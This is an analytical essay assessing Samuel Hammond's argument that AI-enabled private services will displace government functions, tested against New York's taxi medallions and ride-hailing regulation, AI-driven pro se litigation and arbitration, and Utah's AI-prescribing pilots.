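# Samuel Hammond's argument that private AI services will displace government functions

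## What Hammond claims and why

Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that tries to bridge the cultures of Silicon Valley and Washington. In August and September 2023 he published *AI and Leviathan*, three essays about what artificial intelligence might do to the institutions of a liberal democracy. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people escape civil war only by handing enforcement to a strong sovereign. Hammond predicts that if the American government stays as slow as it is now, private services will take over a good deal of what it does. One of his words for this is "displacement", meaning that people and firms move from a government function to a private service, and the public body loses its role although nobody has reformed or abolished it. His small-scale precedent is the way Uber and Lyft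 pushed aside city taxi commissions.

Most of Hammond's predictions appear in the essay of 11 September and are conditional on what he labels the default scenario, in which AI keeps improving while the US government "evolves minimally or not at all." In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a podcast interview from late 2023, the host Gus Docker asked why AI would weaken governments, and Hammond narrowed the claim to "Western liberal governments under constitutional constraints." He expects AI to strengthen the Chinese state, which built up its internet controls after watching the Arab Spring.

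In the default scenario, slow governments "either fragment or recede to a few core competencies," and private organizations supply security, rules and other public goods to those who join them. Hammond calls such a society techno-feudalist, a term he says he means descriptively. He writes that medieval liberty was a lord's liberty to govern his own estate, and he sees gated communities and closed online platforms as modern versions of the estate. Some people would prefer the result, and he told Docker that privatization "doesn't have to be bad." But he worries that a patchwork of private cities and companies would struggle to act together against a shared danger. His timeline ends with engineers in one such city switching on a superintelligent AI when nobody is in a position to stop them.

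### The argument

Hammond starts from an old question in economics, which is why companies exist when an entrepreneur could buy every task from an outside contractor. Ronald Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, because someone has to find the contractor, negotiate the price and check the work. Economists call these transaction costs. When they are high, a company hires employees to do the job instead.

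Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A private company could in principle build a highway, but it would need a deal with every landowner along the route, and any of them could hold out, so the state builds it. Property rights over the air would let polluters and their neighbors negotiate, but a tax on pollution is cheaper to run. On this view, the size of the state depends partly on what it costs private parties to find each other, bargain and monitor their agreements.

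AI makes all of that cheaper. A software agent that follows instructions, works around the clock and never steals needs little supervision. A model that can interpret video can watch for anything a manager can describe in a sentence. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adds that agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements on people's behalf. Private bargaining between neighbors could then settle some conflicts that only blunt regulation can handle today.

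Hammond thinks constitutional rights will push the most intrusive uses of AI into private hands, because those rights bind the government but mostly not private parties. If AI produced a lie detector that was right 99.999% of the time, the Fifth Amendment would protect the accused from having to submit to it, but most private bodies would face no such rule. A federal statute forbids employers to compel a polygraph test, but Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce it once employers could detect lies from a hidden recording of an employee's face. The same asymmetry already exists in everyday life. A shopper has no freedom of speech inside a Walmart, and a comedy club can confiscate phones at the door.

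Hammond also argues that private organizations adopt AI faster than government does. When a company automates a monthly report, it gives the employee who wrote it other work, whereas government tends to keep the post after the task is gone. He adds that procurement rules, judicial review, the Senate filibuster and protests from public-sector unions slow adoption in the United States.

Hammond expects people to leave for private services, partly because the services are better and partly because AI in other people's hands will make open spaces more dangerous. He compares this AI to cheap x-ray glasses that everybody suddenly owns. If even a few people abuse them, society has to give up on privacy, put lead in the walls, or build an agency to police the glasses. He points out that many shared spaces ban peanuts even though fewer than 2% of Americans are allergic. In the same way, a few people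 who misuse AI could make everyone else want to live and shop behind a checkpoint. Hammond calls this shift to private services "substitution away from legacy public goods."

Hammond predicts, for example, that neighborhoods will buy drones and the equivalent of hundreds of doorbell cameras with facial recognition, so that residents get an alert the moment a camera recognizes the gait of a known burglar. He gives only the outcome, but the steps leading to it follow from his premises. Residents now depend on the city police because households that wanted their own patrol would have to find a firm, agree on who pays, and check that the guards do their job. With AI, a camera company does the watching for a subscription and logs every alert, which leaves little to negotiate or check. The city could buy the same cameras, but a police department that tracked every passer-by by face and gait would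 invite constitutional lawsuits. A homeowners' association can write the cameras into its membership terms and tell anyone who objects to live elsewhere. It can also decide at its next meeting, long before the city has finished its procurement. After some years, residents hardly think of calling the police about a stolen package, and the department has lost a function even though it still exists and has the same legal duties.

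Nothing in Hammond's example, though, stops the police from asking the association for its footage, and if the association agrees, the private cameras extend the reach of the state they were supposed to displace. His airport example has a similar problem. He describes airports as small surveillance states that travelers opt into, and he thinks private owners run them better because they can exclude people, have reputations to lose, and owe their customers fewer rights. But public bodies own most American airports, as he notes, and most of the officers who screen passengers work for a federal agency. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government, despite its constitutional limits, built the kind of checkpoint that his argument assigns to private operators.

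### The narrow corridor

Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager but has since "learned to love the state," as he puts it. He came to think that without dramatic technological change, an anarchic world would quickly go back to centralized governments. He also came to see freedom as more fragile than he had supposed, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, liberty survives only in a narrow corridor, where the state can carry out its decisions well enough to keep order and protect people, and society has enough power to keep the state in check. Weakening a government therefore does not in itself make people freer. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have wide autonomy inside a working federal order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban as the provider of order of last resort.

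Bullock and colleagues say a country can leave the corridor by ending up with either a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to provide basic services, maintain order or protect rights. They argue that the corridor is narrow because the state and the groups it governs both keep trying to expand, the right balance differs from country to country, and new technology can shift power to either side without anyone planning it. They ask what would happen to the balance with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

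The absent Leviathan is the 2023 forecast in more academic terms, stated more cautiously. In the essays, Hammond assumes AI's "much faster diffusion through the private sector", whereas in the paper the state hollows out "if AGI diffuses more rapidly among individuals and civil society groups than governments." The paper gives equal room to the opposite case, in which agencies hand whole functions to AI officials and become far more capable, and perhaps far more oppressive.

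Hammond has acknowledged that a private order could be oppressive too. In the interview with Docker, he described Americans voluntarily installing cameras and voice assistants until they have built a Leviathan from the bottom up, which might be worse than the state's because "there's no one that we can appeal to." Docker objected that a customer who dislikes Walmart's rules can go to Target. Hammond agreed that choice and competition are the defense of the liberal model. He is comfortable with Uber's passenger ratings, for instance, but would not be if a single score followed a person from one service to the next. How worrying displacement is therefore depends a lot on how many providers remain.

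### Cheaper monitoring can enlarge the state

It would be easy to read the argument as saying that cheap monitoring shrinks governments. History offers a good counterexample, and Hammond cites it himself. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, studied the growth of the US federal government between 1817 and 1905. (Hammond quotes the 2023 working paper, which drew on railroads and telegraphs; the later version builds its estimates on railroads.)

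They start from the problem that politicians in Washington could not see what a distant customs collector or land agent was doing. Leaders who cannot inspect their officials appoint people they trust, and the limited number of such people keeps the state small. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs offices. Using the railroads of 1850, an inspector would have needed about 148 hours of uninterrupted travel to tour the median district and report back. The 1890 network would have cut that roughly in half.

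To measure the effect, Mastrorocco and Teso digitized 15,801 pages of federal staff registers, covering 304,441 employees outside the Post Office, and identified the county where each person worked. For every decade, they calculated the fastest journey from Washington to each county. Railroads could also increase federal presence by bringing trade, since a richer county gives the government more to tax. To account for this, they compared counties that had similar amounts of new track and similar gains in access to markets, but whose travel time to Washington changed by different amounts because of track laid elsewhere. They also checked travel times to other large cities and found that these made no difference to federal presence.

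If travel times to Washington had not fallen, the share of counties with any federal employee would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower by 1900, a drop of 24% relative to the share observed in 1905. The tax bureaus, where officials had the most opportunity for corruption, drove this effect. Where the journey got shorter, staff turnover fell and fewer colleagues in the same office shared a surname, which fits a shift away from hiring friends and relatives. Mastrorocco and Teso allow that faster communication may also have helped headquarters solve local problems, so monitoring may not explain all of the growth. This hardly matters for Hammond's argument, since AI would presumably help with both monitoring and solving local problems.

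Railroads also enlarged the state in another way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, recounts how Massachusetts set up the first expert railroad commission in 1869 because the old legal system could not cope with the industry. The commission's specialists used the railroads' own tools, such as statistical analysis, standardized accounting and the telegraph. The federal Interstate Commerce Commission followed in 1887. In this case, private companies had the new technology first, and the government responded by learning to use it.

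The travel-time study is about politicians monitoring officials, whereas most of Hammond's examples are about organizations monitoring customers and residents. But the same models can do both, and he has suggested an "Inspector General GPT" that would report on corruption in the civil service. In Coase's terms, cheap monitoring lowers the cost of supervising both contractors and employees. The theory alone does not determine which cost will fall further, or therefore whether the state will grow or shrink. Hammond concedes this, writing that regulators might use AI to write extremely detailed rules, or that the bureaucracy might shrink as compliance becomes automatic.

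Hammond's prediction of a weaker state depends on his premises that rights keep liberal governments from using some of the technology and that private bodies adopt it sooner. The fall in monitoring costs is not enough to explain the prediction, because Chinese officials benefit from the same fall and he expects them to come out stronger.

Those premises don't support all of Hammond's predictions equally. Constitutional rights might explain why a city cannot track every face on the street, but they don't explain why private sensors would displace the National Weather Service, as he also predicts, since nobody has a right against better public forecasts. For functions like forecasting, his argument depends entirely on the private sector adopting AI faster than the government, and he has given a reason to doubt that it will. He told Docker that Microsoft is the US government's biggest supplier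 of information technology and was building language models into the office software that civil servants already use. The government could also catch up after a slow start, whereas constitutional limits rarely go away. But the railroad was unusually easy for a government to benefit from. A department could inspect a customs house faster just by buying its inspector a ticket, while an agency that wants the same from AI has to change how its own staff work.

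The August version predicts a "net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society," which could happen even while a government's budget and powers grew. The default scenario, in which Washington ends up as little more than a web of contracts, is a larger claim. It requires a much wider gap in adoption that lasts for decades.

### After the essays

Hammond promised a Part IV about a better path, "a constrained AI Leviathan," but it seems never to have appeared. When the policy group TechFreedom discussed the series in a March 2024 podcast episode, *AI and State Capacity*, the episode notes linked to three parts. By then, Hammond had told Docker that a constrained Leviathan meant limited government that adopts AI quickly enough to keep pace with everyone else. This requires putting AI into existing agencies and being willing to reorganize them. The remedies in the 2025 paper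 come closest to what Part IV promised. They include privacy-protecting technology, agencies that combine AI with accountable human officials, and large-scale citizen consultation.

He has not scaled the forecast down since. In a later interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said people should by default expect institutions to change as much as they did between pre-industrial and industrial society. In February 2026 he spoke to Forethought, which publishes an interview podcast. Much of that conversation repeated his points from 2023 about falling transaction costs and private alternatives to government functions, courts and regulators being swamped as if by a cyberattack, and Estonia's digital government as a model.

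The conversation also covered what happens when AI lets the authorities enforce existing laws more perfectly. Bullock and colleagues had discussed this the year before, using the example of a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software. The software would roll through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do. Traffic officers can overlook this in a person, but the regulator could see every instance of it in the software. This worry that the state can do too much fits poorly with the default scenario, in which enforcement agencies can handle only a small part of what the law assigns to them.

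## Ride-hailing and the taxi commissions

Uber and Lyft are Hammond's main example of displacement that has already happened. In his telling, a city commission used to decide who could drive a taxi, examine the drivers and protect them from newcomers. Smartphones then cut the transaction costs of finding a ride, and the apps took over the commission's work. Passengers' ratings replaced licenses and exams, the companies could track every car, and the apps set prices, so nobody had to haggle. In the September essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, Hammond describes this as a "microcosmic regime change" that moved the governance of the market from a public commission to competing platforms. He adds that taxis in New York fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% "in just five years."

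### What a medallion was worth

New York did not regulate taxis until the mid-1930s. In 1937 the Haas Act created the medallion, a metal plate on the hood of a cab that gives its owner the right to pick up people who hail it on the street. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* (2014), the original limit was 16,900 medallions. The number fell to 11,787 after the Second World War, stayed there until 1996, and had reached only 13,437 by 2014. The commission set the fare and inspected each cab three times a year. (Haggling was therefore never much of a problem in New York, where the meter ran at a public rate.)

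Buyers and sellers, not the commission, set the price of a medallion. Owners could sell it or lease the cab to other drivers by the shift, so the price reflected how much people expected a medallion to earn. It rose from about $2,500 after the war to an average in 2013 of roughly $967,000 for an individual medallion and $1.15 million for a fleet medallion. According to the fact book, medallions returned 19.5% a year between 2004 and 2012, compared with 3.9% for the S&P 500.

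The city also sold medallions. At an auction of 168 medallions in February 2014, a driver from Bangladesh and his partner paid $910,013 for what he thought would be his retirement fund, according to the law professor Katrina Wyman's *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (2017). By the end of that year prices were falling fast, and 58 buyers from the city's recent auctions had backed out. In February 2025 the commission's chair told the city council that medallions were selling for $90,000 to $200,000, according to a transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025). In October, Nessen and Khalifeh (2026) reported in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* that medallions now sell for around $100,000.

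Uber was only one cause of the collapse in taxi medallion prices. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation found that lenders and brokers had pushed prices far above what a cab's earnings could justify, and that the city had helped by promoting its medallion auctions. But those prices also depended on buyers believing that taxis would keep their monopoly, and ride-hailing apps made that hard to believe.

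They did so without any change to the Haas Act. The medallion monopoly covered only street hails, and New York already had tens of thousands of other cars for hire: neighborhood car services, known as liveries, and black cars, which mostly served companies. The commission licensed these as well, but anyone could enter the business and each company set its own fares. Uber entered the market under these rules. Ordering a car by phone had been a poor substitute for hailing one on the street, and the app made it a good substitute. The limit on medallions stayed in force but lost most of its value. This fits Hammond's idea of displacement very well, except that the apps displaced a rule while the commission that enforced it remained.

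### Taxis' share of New York trips

The 90% starting point holds only if one ignores car services. According to the 2014 fact book, yellow cabs carried about 600,000 passengers a day and liveries about 500,000, so yellow cabs had little more than half the market even before counting black cars. Yellow cabs made only 6% of their pickups outside Manhattan and the airports, and most people who wanted a ride in those areas had long depended on private companies that set their own prices.

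Hammond's figure is more accurate as a comparison between taxis and apps alone. The table includes both yellow cabs and the green cabs that have taken street hails outside central Manhattan since 2013.

| Period | Taxi trips a day | App trips a day | Taxis' share of taxi and app trips | Taxis' share of all for-hire trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 453,000 | 69,000 | 87% | no full count |
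| December 2015 | 453,000 | 168,000 | 73% | no full count |
| 2017 | 351,000 | 439,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 2019 | 254,000 | 701,000 | 27% | 25% |
| 2025 | 134,000 | 666,000 | 17% | 15% |

The 2015 figures come from the commission's *2016 TLC Factbook* (2016). Its taxi number is an average for the whole year, so the December share is probably a little too high. For 2017 and 2019, the taxi numbers are calculated from the app trips and sector percentages in the commission's *2020 TLC Factbook* (2020). In 2017, for example, 439,000 app trips were 50% of the total, so the total was 878,000 and the taxis' 40% was about 351,000. The 2025 row comes from the *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026), who reported over 320 million trips, including 243 million by app and 28 million by other car services, which leaves about 49 million for taxis.

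Taxis' share of the combined market fell from 87% to 27% between the start of 2015 and 2019. Hammond is right about the collapse but exaggerates how far it went. The latest share, about 15% of all trips, is also rising, since taxi trips grew by 16% in 2025 while app trips grew by 1.7%. Some of that growth comes from Uber, which now passes many requests to yellow cabs, so passengers who get one are using both the private platform and the medallion system. The commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) reports more than 800,000 such requests in Manhattan in a single month, which would be about a fifth of a typical month's taxi rides if the cabs accepted them all.

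The table also shows that most app rides did not replace taxi rides. At first, Uber's gains nearly matched the taxis' losses. In *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City*, the data analyst Todd Schneider (2016) found that yellow cabs lost 60,000 trips a day in the year to January 2016 while Uber gained 70,000. But between early 2015 and 2019, the apps added over 600,000 trips a day while taxis lost about 200,000. The other app trips must have come from car services, public transit, private cars and people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

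### The same commission

The body that issues New York's taxi medallions also licenses Uber and Lyft. When the apps arrived in 2011, it told them to get a license as a car-service base, a company that dispatches liveries and black cars, or to work with a business that had one. Their vehicles and drivers needed licenses too. Uber therefore never simply operated outside the law in New York, although Wyman points out that the rules were lighter for app cars than for yellow cabs, which put the cabs at a disadvantage. Taxi owners around the country sued, arguing that governments had in effect taken their property. As of early 2017, no court had awarded them compensation. Wyman sees no general economic case for compensation, though she thinks fairness might justify paying some owners.

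The commission was slow to adopt the technology itself, much as Hammond would expect. It ran a two-year pilot before passing permanent rules for hailing taxis by app in January 2015. About 41% of app requests for taxis went unanswered in 2014. Mayor Bill de Blasio tried to limit the growth of app fleets in the summer of 2015 but retreated after Uber campaigned against him, partly through an app feature that showed customers the long waits it said the limit would cause.

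Three years later the city council passed Local Law 147 of 2018, which allowed the commission for the first time to limit the number of for-hire vehicles, and the city stopped issuing most new licenses. The pause was supposed to last a year but is still in force, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The fleet of 103,618 is 14% smaller than in August 2019. New York now limits the number of ride-hailing vehicles much as it limits taxis through medallions, which ride-hailing companies had made nearly worthless.

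The commission also regulates what the apps pay. In 2019 it set a minimum for each trip, based on minutes and miles, and it has raised the rates repeatedly since. The minimum was meant to leave a full-time driver with at least the city's minimum wage, then $15 an hour, after expenses. The formula required higher pay when drivers spent more time without passengers, so the companies got around this by locking drivers out of the app when demand was low. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. In June 2025 the commission added protections against lockouts and raised the minimum again.

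Drivers must still take a 24-hour course and pass an 80-question test on traffic safety, geography, customer service and human rights law before they get a license. The commission extended its driver course from taxi drivers to all for-hire drivers in 2016, so the apps' arrival led to more people taking it. Passengers' ratings supplemented the public license.

Much of this regulation depends on the apps' own technology. Until 2008, yellow-cab drivers recorded their trips by hand. The large app companies now send the commission the time, place and length of every trip and the driver's pay, and the commission could hardly enforce a per-minute pay minimum without those records. The railroads had helped Washington's inspectors in much the same way. The commission licenses about 118,000 vehicles, roughly twice as many as in 2014, and 82,225 of them work for the high-volume apps, according to its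 *Van Hailin' 2025 Report*. It is spending $180 million to rebuild its inspection station.

Hammond is right, though, that the platforms took over some of the governing. They set the fare, choose which driver gets which passenger, and decide when a driver loses work over a bad rating. Uber can change its prices by the minute, while the commission has raised the yellow-cab fare only once in the last 14 years, according to *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026). The commission's staff now recommend regular increases in line with inflation.

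### California and Texas

California is a better example of companies entering without permission. In 2012 its Public Utilities Commission fined Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, $20,000 each for operating without authority. They kept operating, and in September 2013 the commission created a new legal category for them, the "transportation network company." These companies had to check drivers' criminal records, train them, inspect their cars and carry $1 million of insurance for each incident. The change also shifted power from cities to the state, because California cities regulate taxis but got no say over how many app cars used their streets.

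In 2019 California's legislature passed a law that would probably have made ride-hailing drivers employees. The companies had ignored the law in the past, but this time they spent around $200 million on a ballot measure to change it. In November 2020 voters passed the measure, Proposition 22, which kept drivers as contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits.

Austin's city council required fingerprint checks for app drivers, and Uber and Lyft put a measure on the ballot to replace that rule with a weaker one. They spent more than $8 million on the campaign but lost 56% to 44% in May 2016, and both left the city within days. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including a local nonprofit called RideAustin, took over many of the rides. Uber and Lyft then lobbied the state legislature, and they returned to Austin as soon as Texas passed a law in May 2017 that put a state licensing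 department in charge of ride-hailing and voided the cities' rules.

Austin had shown that it could enforce its rule and still have ride-hailing, but the Texas legislature took that power away. Companies would not have needed the legislature if the market had already been making the city's regulation irrelevant. Hammond's account accommodates a public commission and private platforms, but not a state that takes power from its cities at a company's request. Many other states have passed similar laws, so this route is at least as common as New York's.

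### How much the precedent can prove

Taxi commissions regulated private taxi businesses, so riders who switched to Uber moved from one group of private businesses to another. This is very different from a family leaving a public school or a neighborhood giving up on the police, because the government supplies those services itself and pays for them through taxes. Hammond does say that it was the market's *governance* that changed hands, so this difference does not refute him. But it does make ride-hailing better evidence for his predictions about inspectors and licensing boards than for those about schools and policing.

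Investors also paid for much of the early growth. Using financial results reported in the press, the transport consultant Hubert Horan estimated in 2016 that Uber's passengers were paying only 41% of the cost of their trips. Uber did not report a full year of operating profit until 2023. A private service that can lose money for over a decade will draw customers from a regulated one much faster than better technology alone would. Still, New Yorkers kept riding after the cheap fares ended, so subsidies better explain how quickly they switched than why they stayed.

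Hammond answers such complaints by arguing that riders gained a great deal. The best-known estimate, by Cohen and colleagues (2016), a group that included Uber employees, supports him. It relied on Uber's rounding of surge prices. Two riders could face almost the same conditions but see different prices because the calculated surge fell just below the rounding point for one and just above it for the other. The economists compared how many riders took the ride at each price, and estimated that each dollar spent on UberX, the company's basic service, gave riders about $1.60 of benefit beyond what they had paid. Investors were subsidizing fares in 2015, the year of the data, so they funded part of that benefit.

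Hammond also admits that ride-hailing hurt cab drivers. In the interview with Docker that The Cognitive Revolution republished, he mentioned the suicides of New York cab drivers and said the change was dramatic for those affected but "for everyone else, it was a huge positive improvement." At least eight drivers killed themselves in 2018 as medallion prices fell. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Driving to death* that at least four yellow-cab drivers died on the job in the summer of 2026, and that several of them had been choosing between working long hours and getting medical treatment. One, Babacar Dem, was paying at least $800 a week toward owning his cab and had fallen about $3,800 behind. In October, after years of conflict, the taxi workers' union, Uber and a hedge fund with more than 2,000 medallions jointly asked the city and the state for a driver health fund, paid for by an existing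 surcharge on cab rides.

"Everyone else" may be too broad. Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt (2019) estimated that each additional year of ride-hailing in a large American city cut bus ridership by 1.7% and rail ridership by 1.3%. Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), using data from the apps' early years, found instead that Uber raised ridership at the average transit agency by 5% after two years. Ride-hailing plausibly harmed transit, especially once the apps had grown, but this is less certain than the harm to medallion owners.

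Hammond's other defense is competition, since a rider who dislikes Uber can open Lyft. New York had four large apps in 2019 and now has two, Uber and Lyft. Uber's *New York City* page reports nearly 180 million trips in 2025, about three quarters of the app market. Two companies may be enough to keep fares and waiting times in check, but competition between them did not protect drivers from lockouts, which the commission ended up handling.

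The deepest objection concerns what people expect from a city. For *Disrupting D.C.* (2023), Katie Wells, Kafui Attoh and Declan Cullen interviewed drivers, officials, lobbyists and organizers in Washington, D.C. In 2012 the city council considered a minimum fare for Uber but dropped it after customers sent tens of thousands of emails in about a day. Wells and her co-authors argue that Uber succeeded because it offered a quick fix for problems the city was handling badly, such as unreliable transit, scarce jobs and taxi drivers who passed by Black passengers. As residents came to rely on Uber, they expected less from local government, and politicians felt less pressure to do better.

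This is close to Hammond's mechanism, although Wells and her co-authors regret the result much more than he does. The mechanism could weaken public services even where every regulator keeps its powers. Interviews in one city can't establish how much Uber lowered expectations and how much it benefited from expectations that were already low, and the study describes both. But Washington has at times supported public services, as in 2018, when it raised its tax on app rides from 1% to 6% to help fund the Metro.

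Companies that enter a market without permission can force a change in the law if they win enough customers before officials act. But changing the law does not necessarily remove the regulator, and New York's became stronger. The tactic also requires a product people can start using before anyone approves it. Hammond expects driverless taxis to be the next step, but in California companies need permits from two state agencies before they can charge passengers for driverless rides. Six weeks after his essay appeared, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, following a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service the next year.

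## Disputes, medicine and safety inspection

In the September essay, Hammond predicts that between 2032 and 2035 private AI services will begin to take over three government functions: settling disputes, approving treatments, and inspecting food and workplaces. These services can't spread as easily as Uber did, because customers get little from them unless a court, a pharmacist or an insurer accepts the result.

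### AI lawsuits and AI arbitrators

In Hammond's scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. The version on the Foundation for American Innovation site has courts then sorting cases by type, with civil and commercial disputes increasingly going to private arbitration, where both sides agree, usually by contract, to accept a decision made outside the courts. AI judges in these arbitrations process terabytes of evidence and deliver "provably neutral decisions in an afternoon." In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said courts could cope by adopting AI judges themselves, but he doubts that institutions that still employ human stenographers will do so in time.

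More people are already suing without lawyers. For about two decades, people without lawyers appeared in roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people representing themselves filed 41,490 suits in 2025, about 50% more than in 2023. The growth is in cases that mostly need a well-organized account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes, while patent and securities fraud cases show almost none. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

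AI detectors are unreliable for exact numbers, though. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings (Stanford HAI, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that AI is behind the surge. It compares other litigants with prisoners, who often sue without lawyers but mostly can't use chatbots, across 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or 5.7 points after allowing for a trend that began earlier.

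Their model also explains why AI creates new claims as well as taking work from lawyers. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person acting alone wins 20% of the time and puts $2,000 worth of effort into the paperwork. Suing alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000. Below that range, the expected winnings don't cover the paperwork, and above it, the lawyer's better odds justify the fee. If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork to $500, the range widens to between $2,500 and $23,750. Most of the added range is at the bottom, among claims that nobody would have filed before.

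So far, AI has therefore brought people into the public courts rather than displacing the courts. Lawyers haven't lost business either. Household spending on legal services has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, and the largest American firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025.

The extra cases burden the courts. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses and orders that self-represented cases generate in their first 180 days. By the spring of 2025, the volume per court was 158% above its average before AI. The cases weren't ending any sooner, and only Congress can add federal judges. Judges have to read even hopeless claims before dismissing them, and most of these plaintiffs will probably lose. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. *Courts ‘cannot provide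 an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) takes its headline from a warning that a justice of British Columbia's appeal court gave litigants that October. ACEDS's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some American federal judges want courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting access.

The move to AI arbitrators has barely begun. The American Arbitration Association, one of the main private arbitration bodies in the United States, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first, the tool handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided without hearing witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the National Law Review, claims were initially capped at $25,000. The association has since opened the tool to commercial cases. The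 AI summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which the parties don't see. A human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final version.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the disputes law firm Quinn Emanuel. Both sides have to agree to use the tool, and Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page now advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. The association attributes these figures to early results but doesn't give the number of cases.

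Both sides will still have to agree to arbitration, even if the technology becomes excellent. Someone who sues a police department has no arbitration contract with it, and a department that usually wins in court has little reason to sign one. So arbitration can't take many of the growing number of civil rights claims out of the courts. It is more promising for consumer credit disputes, because many card agreements already require it.

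Mass claims can overwhelm arbitrators too. In 2019 more than 5,000 DoorDash couriers demanded arbitration at about the same time, as the company's contracts required. DoorDash refused to pay the roughly $9.5 million in filing fees, and in February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate. AI would make mass claims like this much easier to prepare.

The couriers needed a judge because an arbitrator can't force anyone to turn up or pay. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner asks a court to confirm the award, which then becomes a judgment that officials can enforce by seizing money or property. The court doesn't rehear the case, but it can throw out an award on a few grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties granted. A court might throw out an award that AI mostly wrote. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an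 apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

Some private forums do resolve disputes without courts. Well before ChatGPT existed, eBay was settling around 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, mostly by software (Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy, *Digital Justice*, 2017). A marketplace can do this if it controls the payment, since it can refund the buyer, charge the seller and close the account of anyone who objects. eBay's system is probably the best evidence for Hammond's view of disputes. This approach works well for a missing parcel, but in a car crash or a divorce, nobody holds the disputed money in advance.

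### Prescriptions and new drugs

Hammond expects doctors to defend their licensed monopoly, lose, and adopt AI. He also imagines personalized health services that work around medical privacy laws to get patients' genetic data. Patients already ask AI about their health without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI (2026) reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health.

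It is less clear how much people benefit from asking chatbots for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Those models date from 2024, so the gap has probably narrowed. But however good the advice becomes, a pharmacist can't legally dispense a prescription drug on a chatbot's recommendation.

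Utah has begun to let AI prescribe some medications. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company for a limited time, in return for conditions and data. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications that treat chronic conditions. A renewal repeats a decision that a doctor has already made, but a second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

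In a pilot approved by Utah, Nolla's AI can issue initial prescriptions, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

These stages should catch common mistakes but not rare ones. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no errors appear in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. So even if the physicians found no serious error in 500 patients, the AI might still be making one in about every 170, which is tolerable for acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

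The pilots fit Hammond's displacement argument poorly. Patients move from a private doctor to a private AI, but the state still decides who may prescribe, much as New York's taxi commission kept its role when Uber arrived. Nolla's product is worth more than a chatbot's advice only because Utah recognizes its prescriptions as valid, and Utah can withdraw that recognition. The state also moved quickly. This doesn't refute Hammond's default scenario, which is mostly about the federal government, but it does show that an American government can adopt AI early in a field as tightly controlled as medicine.

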